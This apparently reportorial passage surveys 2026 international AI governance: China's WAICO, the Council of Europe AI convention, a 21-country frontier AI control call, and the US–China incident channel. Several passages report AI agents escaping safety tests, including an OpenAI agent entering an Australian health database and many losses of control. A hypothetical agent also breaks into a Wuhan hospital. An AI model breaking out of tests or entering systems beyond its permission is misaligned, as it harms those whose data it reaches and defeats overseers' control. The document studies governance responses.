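The newer binding measures mostly deal with other problems. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and rules, in force since July 2026, for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users.

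TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published that September, gives severe risks much more attention. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that humans could become unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. The framework includes a principle on preventing loss of control, guidelines for research and development, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

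But no law obliges companies to follow the framework, which was drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China has one national framework, whereas California lets each company write its own safety framework and then holds the company to it.

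The Chinese government may know far more about its companies' research than the filings contain, because it can summon executives informally and it funds some of the work. Outsiders can't tell how much it learns this way.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Abroad, China is promoting a much less strict institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

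Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The first 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea or any EU country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, though adding up national figures gives about 40%.

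China is the only WAICO member with a large AI industry, so if the organisation ever set rules for frontier developers, nearly all the companies affected would be Chinese.

The agreement is a treaty, which the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that the organisation now had 38 founding members, and that work to get it running was continuing (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

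WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its first priority is helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and better access to the technology. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' work on AI. In July 2025 the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

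Chinese officials have emphasised the freedom WAICO would leave its members. They have not presented it as a body that could inspect a data centre, demand a company's documents or punish a member. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) write that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. A WAICO guideline on frontier models would bind Alibaba only if Beijing turned it into Chinese law, and Beijing can already pass such a law without WAICO.

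WAICO's modest role probably helped it attract members. A poor country without frontier developers gains little from a right to inspect those elsewhere, and more from cheap models and trained engineers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO could eventually make its help conditional on safety standards, but that would put pressure on the countries receiving AI rather than the country building it.

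### Could experts and peer pressure produce compliance?

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argues for a stronger WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang bases part of the argument on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. Article 38 of its founding treaty requires states to notify the organisation when they depart from a standard. Huang argues that nearly all countries came to adopt the standards without sanctions because other states could see who had departed from them.

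Standing committees of AI safety specialists would write the standards. They might decide, for example, that developers should test whether a model can help with biological weapons before using it internally. A government that let its companies skip the test would have to tell the other members, who could then ask why or avoid the country's products. No inspector would have to enter a laboratory, which makes the idea easier for a secretive government to accept.

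Huang concedes that such expert bodies can only make recommendations, and so wants to place them within a binding treaty. States would first agree on a general framework, then add stricter protocols as they became willing. Huang also proposes a facility to evaluate frontier models. This design is Huang's own and goes far beyond the cooperation that WAICO's founders have announced.

The comparison with aviation also leaves out some of the pressure on states to comply. Under the same treaty, countries must recognise each other's aircraft certificates only if these meet the minimum standards, so an airline from a country with lax rules can lose access to foreign airports. ICAO also audits how well states supervise safety. Airlines need to land abroad, whereas an AI company can use a model for research without offering it in another country.

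Peer visibility also depends on notices being honest and on peers being able to judge them. A government hiding a dangerous project would not report it. Most WAICO members have few specialists who could question a Chinese notice, and some will depend on China for their AI. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be pluralistic or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

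The United States could supply the missing expertise, but it is unlikely to accept standards from a body that China founded and hosts.

### What foreign governments can check

Under China's filing system, officials in every province collect documents from AI companies and test their models. This weakens a common objection to a global regime, that Beijing could not or would not make its companies disclose anything. China could support an international limit on frontier AI by extending the filing duty to internal models above a compute threshold and adding tests for dangerous capabilities. This would require new rules and more specialists, but no new kind of authority.

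The harder problem is that foreign governments can read a model's name and filing number but have no right to see the self-assessment or question the company. If China declared that no Chinese developer was training a model above an agreed limit, the United States could not use the filings to check. A message through the US–China incident channel would contain only what the Chinese government chose to share. China has the same problem in reverse, since it can't read what OpenAI sends to regulators in the EU or California.

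Foreign governments can check some Chinese models without Beijing's help. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did in 2025. Such tests can reveal a good deal about what a released model can do, but much less about how the company trained it and nothing about any stronger model the company keeps for its own research.

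## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has produced a treaty with legal duties on AI but very little organisation to enforce them. This is nearly the reverse of China's WAICO, whose founding treaty creates an organisation but no rules for AI developers. The Council is a human rights body with 46 member states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States, Canada, Japan and the EU helped negotiate the convention, but China, India and Russia did not take part.

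The convention's duties do not bind anyone yet because too few states have ratified it, but its text is useful evidence of how much governments will promise one another.

### What a party must do

The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no compute threshold. Most of its articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country that already has suitable laws doesn't need to pass new ones.

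Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Article 14, on remedies, is more precise. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that the relevant information is documented, given to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Under Article 15, parties must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

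Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", tests before its first use. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each decides for itself. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources.

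A government could satisfy several of these articles with modest laws. Article 14 would still be an improvement in a country where officials can refuse someone a benefit without revealing that software made the decision.

### The choice over private companies

Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to other companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. It can change its declaration at any time.

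Negotiators fought hard over this article, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies by default but let states exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which mostly won, but the European Commission secured the compulsory declaration.

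A party that does not apply the convention's rules to companies must still address the risks from their AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, though the text does not specify how much is enough. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in system and sometimes describes companies as simply excluded, which slightly understates the obligation.

In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed three declarations on whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will apply them, through the AI Act, to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. Norway also chose to apply them but did not name a law. Ukraine chose other measures, which it did not specify. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan signed without a declaration and can wait until they ratify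 to make one.

### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. A military project to build a frontier model would therefore fall outside the treaty.

The research exemption is narrower. It covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes from a test and gets into a database of patients' records could clearly interfere with privacy. The convention seems to reach further here than the EU's AI Act, whose coverage of such tests is uncertain.

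Even where the research exemption applies, Article 25 requires parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts" and in the private sector. This is the closest the convention comes to requiring disclosure of companies' research. But the duty falls on governments, applies only "as appropriate", and covers only information they have.

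### What a Swiss company would disclose

Suppose a company in Zurich has trained a large general-purpose model and sells a tool built on it that screens requests for money. Suppose also that Switzerland has ratified the convention and that no other law applies.

The company does not have to disclose anything on the day the treaty takes effect, because Switzerland must first amend its own laws, according to *No Swiss AI Act* by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer. The Swiss government is drafting an act on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and plans to consult the public in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a web page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM.

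If a canton uses the tool for welfare claims and rejects a woman's application, Switzerland must make sure she can find out enough to contest the decision. She would probably need to know that the canton used AI, what data about her it used and what counted against her. The canton would have to get much of this from the company. It would also want documentation for the oversight body and evidence that the company had checked, for instance, whether the tool rejects foreigners more often than equally poor Swiss citizens.

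If a private bank uses the same tool for loans, what a rejected borrower is told depends on Switzerland's declaration. The borrower should get much the same information under Norway's option, but the Swiss government could try something milder under Ukraine's. In February 2026, the government's advisory board discussed implementing the convention through voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, by the law firm CMS, notes that a minimal implementation would put stronger obligations on the state than on private actors.

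In either case, the convention would not specifically require the company to reveal its training compute, its tests for biological weapons, a theft of its model weights or its plans for the next model. The convention's disclosure rules mainly serve people who want to challenge a decision, and a foreign government would learn very little about frontier AI from them.

### Signatures and ratifications

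The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A three-month waiting period follows, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the next month.

| Status at the end of November 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Ratified | EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Signed only, Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
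| Signed only, other countries | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

According to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, two months after its parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The October edition of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October, and the November edition lists no further signatures or ratifications.

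The EU acts for 27 countries, but it counts as one signatory and is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If all three came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

### Reports without inspectors

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference on what it has done about public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. With a start in April 2027, the first reports could arrive as late as spring 2029. The Conference can discuss them, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably.

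It cannot send inspectors, demand a company's documents or fine anyone. The treaty has no court of its own, so parties that disagree about the convention must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. Hoxtell expects the European Court of Human Rights to draw on the convention when it interprets existing human rights law. That could matter in Norway or Britain, but the court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan. A party can withdraw from the convention with a little over three months' notice.

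Each party's domestic oversight bodies would do the substantive checking. How much the other parties learn depends on the format of the reports. The Conference will choose that format under rules of procedure that it must adopt by consensus, so one reluctant government among the early members could make it hard to demand detailed reports.

### The Global Public Policy Institute's assessment

Hoxtell used published documents and seven interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees were a government negotiator, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a European Commission official, an AI expert, and a representative each from civil society and business. Hoxtell judged the convention on whether it can survive political and technical change ("robustness"), whether it can achieve its goals ("effectiveness"), and how open and accountable it is ("democracy").

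The convention did best on robustness, because general principles go out of date more slowly than rules about particular technologies. Hoxtell expects the provisions on companies and national security to limit its effectiveness. Its record on democracy was mixed, since 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part, but governments kept them out of the drafting group.

Seven interviews, mostly with people who had been involved in the talks, are a good way to learn why the text came out as it did. The treaty was not in force, so the finding on its effectiveness is a forecast, though it seems a sensible one. Hoxtell also thought the convention would probably get the five ratifications it needs, which is still possible but has taken a while.

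### Did weaker duties buy more signatures?

Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. American negotiators insisted that the United States could sign only if each country could choose how to treat companies, and it signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Business representatives largely stopped coming to the plenary meetings after a draft appeared in July 2023, because they had realised that the treaty would impose few obligations on them.

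The United States wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU refused because its members keep control of their own security policy, and national security was exempted. Europe's negotiators had little to lose by giving way on whether the convention covered companies, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless.

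The concession on companies has so far led to signatures but little else. None of the four countries that pressed for it has ratified the convention, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. Even if the United States did ratify, it might cite something like the White House's voluntary Joint Commitment as its "other appropriate measures".

Other states have also been slow to ratify, even though the convention's duties are weak. Part of the reason is the time it takes to prepare domestic law. Switzerland, for example, decided to join in February 2025 and is still drafting the necessary law. But a state also gains little by ratifying, because it can give its citizens the same rights without a treaty, and membership does not let it inspect anyone else's AI. A treaty limiting frontier AI would demand much more of governments, but it would also offer them restraint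 by their rivals, which they cannot get alone. The convention's slow progress is therefore weak evidence about whether they would join such a treaty.

### Tightening a framework later

Defenders of the convention can reply that a framework treaty is only meant as a start. The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. In principle, parties could add a protocol (a separate treaty linked to the first) requiring them to share incident reports or admit inspectors.

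The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly committed states to research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. It also let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered and bind the minority to the new limits. Climate policy is less encouraging. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission targets to a 1992 framework convention, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada later withdrew from it.

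The Council of Europe extends its treaties this way, but usually slowly. Its Cybercrime Convention dates from 2001, and the protocol that helps police obtain electronic evidence from other countries opened for signature 21 years later, in 2022. Hungary ratified that protocol only in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, February 2026). If a disclosure protocol for AI took as long, it would open in 2045. The 1981 data protection convention got a major update in 2018, which Moldova ratified in May 2026 (datepersonale.md, *The Republic of Moldova has signed the instrument of ratification*, 2026).

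The AI convention also lacks the features that made the ozone treaties easy to tighten. The Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it, so a single government can block it. A protocol avoids that veto but binds only the states that ratify it. The EU could join one on frontier models fairly easily, since its companies already have similar duties, while the United States could stay in the convention and ignore the protocol. China did not help draft the convention, so it could join only if it were invited and every existing party agreed.

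## Calls for an international oversight body, and the US–China incident channel

On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published an appeal in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. They want the world to consider creating a body to verify compliance with common standards, which the Council of Europe's convention does not provide. Three days later, the United States and China agreed on a much smaller measure, a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

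### The call from 21 countries

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among the signatories German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. They start from the summer's series of escapes from safety tests.

The statement "A call for control of frontier AI models" asks companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before a model's launch and an assessment by qualified outside experts, who must have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional bodies to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks the members of the United Nations to build on what already exists and consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance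 and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The demand for testing would change fairly little for EU members, because the AI Act and its Code of Practice already cover most of it. Elsewhere, mandatory testing would probably need a new law. Companies do not always arrange access for testing voluntarily. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

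The capability threshold is the most ambitious idea in the statement, and it depends on disclosure. Suppose states agreed to meet as soon as a model could do most of the research at the company that built it. The company would be the first to know that the model had reached this threshold, perhaps months before it released anything. Shared incident reports would not reveal this, because a model can become very capable without causing an incident. The body would need regular test results for internal models, such as the 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues propose.

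The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China matter most because nearly all frontier developers are based there. But not signing does not always mean opposition. France took the subject to the UN Security Council the next day, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

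The signatories do have some leverage, though none of the statement's demands involves using it. The Commission can close the EU market to a model, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The United States could not have vetoed the meeting itself, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions.

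The ministers got a fresh example that day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database. The intrusion happened in June, while the company was running an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records about individual patients, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until about three months after it happened.

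France argued that AI makes it easier to get expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The argument has a legal purpose, because the UN Security Council can impose duties on every country only after it finds a threat to international peace. AI that helps someone build a biological weapon fits that description much better than a biased hiring tool does.

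The United States wanted no such role for the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objected to rules and institutions, not to dialogue itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

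According to the Center, China took the opposite position to the United States in responding to France. In July, President Xi Jinping had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. But China risks little by supporting global governance in general terms while the United States is certain to refuse. Nobody has yet made China choose between its support for common rules and its reluctance to let foreigners examine its models.

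### What each institution could make binding

A new oversight body would need a legal basis, and the institutions that governments mention most often differ greatly in what they can require.

| Institution | What it can make binding | Main obstacle to AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Decisions that every UN member must carry out | A veto by the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
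| UN General Assembly | The UN's own budget and internal arrangements | Its resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Nothing | It has no right to demand information |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nothing | It is a forum for discussion |
| G20 | Nothing | Each member must pass its own laws |

The Security Council has passed something close to world legislation. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that bar terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also set up a committee to receive states' reports. A resolution on AI could take the same form. It would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it.

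Resolution 1540 passed because it did not limit the permanent members' own arsenals. An AI resolution might pass on similar terms if, for example, it required states to punish anyone who knowingly supplied terrorists with a model that could help them make nerve gas. But a resolution requiring OpenAI or Alibaba to let outsiders test its next model would affect companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto the resolution.

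The General Assembly has no veto, and its members' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements in September's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Assembly can have a treaty drafted and invite states to join it, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The process can also be slow. The Assembly started work on a convention against cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later.

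In August 2025 the Assembly created two AI bodies, both limited to non-military uses. One of them, the Scientific Panel, consists of 40 experts who summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. In September it published an account of the Hugging Face attack. Such accounts give small countries the same facts as large ones. But the Panel cannot order companies to hand over their logs, so it will know most about the incidents that companies or victims choose to describe.

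The Global Dialogue brought together heads of government, companies and experts in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Chronicle.lu (2026). Governments can use it to find allies for a treaty, but they do not negotiate one there.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 looks formally weaker than any UN institution because it has no founding treaty or permanent staff, but its members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and India, and its leaders' promises can later become national law. In 2021 the leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. The EU, Britain and Japan passed laws to introduce it, but the United States did not and later negotiated an exemption for American companies.

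An AI agreement could go the same way. Burnham might persuade the G20 to endorse testing before release, and most members might then require it, but the country with the most frontier developers might exempt them.

### Demands from scientists and company staff

The governments' appeal followed others from people with no power to regulate. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and a loss of human control. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that no AI should do or that nobody should do with AI. The signatories include ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

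eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that the call differs from earlier open letters because it seeks binding rules, and that Musk, Altman and Amodei had not joined it. Semafor quoted the letter's request for "clear and verifiable" lines, but thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact them. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, that scepticism looks justified.

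Some red lines would be easier to verify than others. An inspector with access to a model could test whether it can copy itself to another computer. Verifying a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would mean inspecting military command systems, which no nuclear power will open to foreigners. Governments find this kind of ban easier to promise, partly because nobody can check whether they are complying.

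On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support international efforts to manage the advance of frontier AI, and wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). If they do automate it, development might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

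This statement is useful evidence because its signatories include people who can see research that their employers do not publish. It also shows how little information outsiders have. A government that wants to know how close OpenAI or Google is to automating its research can read a sentence in an open letter, but the sentence includes no share of computing power, test score or date. Fortune (2026) notes the usual objection to slowing down, that China would gain the advantage, and the usual reply from some experts, that a deal could include mutual limits and verification.

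### Duties that states may already have

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lawyers can begin with customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

The most useful precedent is a 1949 International Court of Justice ruling on naval mines. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. It found that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another country's rights.

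By this reasoning, if the US government knows that an American company's agents are inside an Australian server, it should warn Australia. But a government that has heard nothing from the company can say it did not know, so the principle gives governments a reason to stay uninformed. Many states also dispute whether the principle binds them online. Enforcement would be difficult. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, and Albania took more than forty years to pay Britain.

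The 21 governments could try to clarify the law without asking the United States or China. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice by a vote that no country can veto. It did so on climate change, and in July 2025 the court found that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. An opinion on AI would take a couple of years and would not bind anyone directly, but it might give victims' lawyers, or a government deciding whether to regulate, a firmer legal basis than they have now.

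### How the US–China channel came about

The United States was meanwhile negotiating with China, the one country whose cooperation it could not do without. The two governments had tried to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, with little success. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi agreed to try again. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on dangers both countries face, such as cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems. They advised keeping export controls out of the talks and sending technical experts along with senior officials.

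The American proposal was similarly narrow. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that round of trade negotiations included the two countries' first dialogue on AI within the trade framework (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi approved the channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

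There is no single public text of the US–China announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's version. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents".

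The White House uses SI for AI in general, so its text does not limit the channel to machines that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's announcement does not use it. The difference is probably harmless, though it shows that the two governments have not done much work on definitions.

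*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel is a political promise. If China learned of a serious incident and kept quiet, the United States could complain but could not cite a treaty that China had broken.

### What the two governments have left open

So far the governments have agreed to set up the channel and have settled its general subject and a date for more talks. On 10 November Bessent described it as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He gave no start date for the channel and no procedure for handling an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence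 Incidents* (2026).

A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both sides wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not defined "minimum". China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks so that the technology always stays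 under human control. Neither account describes a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If so, the officials who would operate the channel still have to settle its details.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). During the interview, he changed the scope from "any military decisions" to "major" military operations. The difference is large, because a drone that picks its own target may make a military decision without starting a major operation. In 2024, Xi and President Biden endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise includes a way to verify it.

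The same trip showed how little the two sides trust each other. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders' next meeting is in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an alert might fail

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent breaks into a Wuhan hospital's computers. The company would first have to notice the break-in, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face attack.

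The company then needs to tell the US government, but no federal law specifically requires it to. California's SB 53 would not help much, because it generally excludes escapes that cause no casualties. The White House could therefore have an excellent line to Beijing but not know there was an incident to report. China's incident rules have a similar gap.

If officials in Washington do find out, they have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report. OpenAI alone has admitted more than 80 losses of control, and reporting every such incident would soon annoy the people who read the messages. But if officials waited for deaths, they would report the Wuhan break-in too late to help. A sensible trigger might be an agent's unauthorised entry into a computer in the other country, whatever damage it does.

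An incident channel also works only if someone in Beijing answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. Kelly and colleagues recommend, in the title of their paper, "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Regular test messages and named officials on both sides would help build that habit with little effort.

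Finally, to remove the agent, the hospital's technicians would need to know which accounts it stole, where it connected from and which software flaw it used. American officials might hesitate to disclose the flaw if their own intelligence services also exploited it. Chinese officials might wonder whether the "accident" was really an espionage operation that someone had discovered. A warning is more believable if it includes logs that the recipient can compare with its own, which is a reason to agree in advance on what an alert must contain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

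The United States could repair part of this chain without needing China's consent by requiring companies to notify a federal agency of any escape into an outside system within, say, 24 hours. The agency would also have other uses for the reports.

### The nuclear notification convention of 1986

Governments have quickly reached a binding agreement on accident warnings before. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off an alarm at a Swedish power plant. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The United States, the Soviet Union and China had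 joined by the end of 1988.

| | 1986 convention | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Two separate announcements |
| What triggers a notice | An actual or likely release of radioactivity that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None announced |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely course and measurements | Not announced |
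| Recipients | The IAEA and states that the accident may affect | The other government |
| Who operates it | Contact points that each state must name | Not announced |
| Right to inspect | None | None |

The convention fills most of the gaps in the channel in a few pages of fairly plain text. States must also answer requests for further information promptly. They may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to. An AI version would probably exempt military projects too, and the exemption would matter more if armies began to build their own frontier models.

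The negotiators started from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985, which experts turned into a treaty over the summer. No such text is ready for AI, but officials could write one before they need it, using definitions and deadlines from the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws.

The duty also placed little burden on states, which only had to share facts about an accident that had already happened and kept full control over how they built and ran their reactors. A treaty on the safety of civilian nuclear power plants came only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on national reports and questions from other members. If AI regulation follows the same order, a duty to report incidents could come fairly soon after a bad enough accident, and rules on development could come much later.

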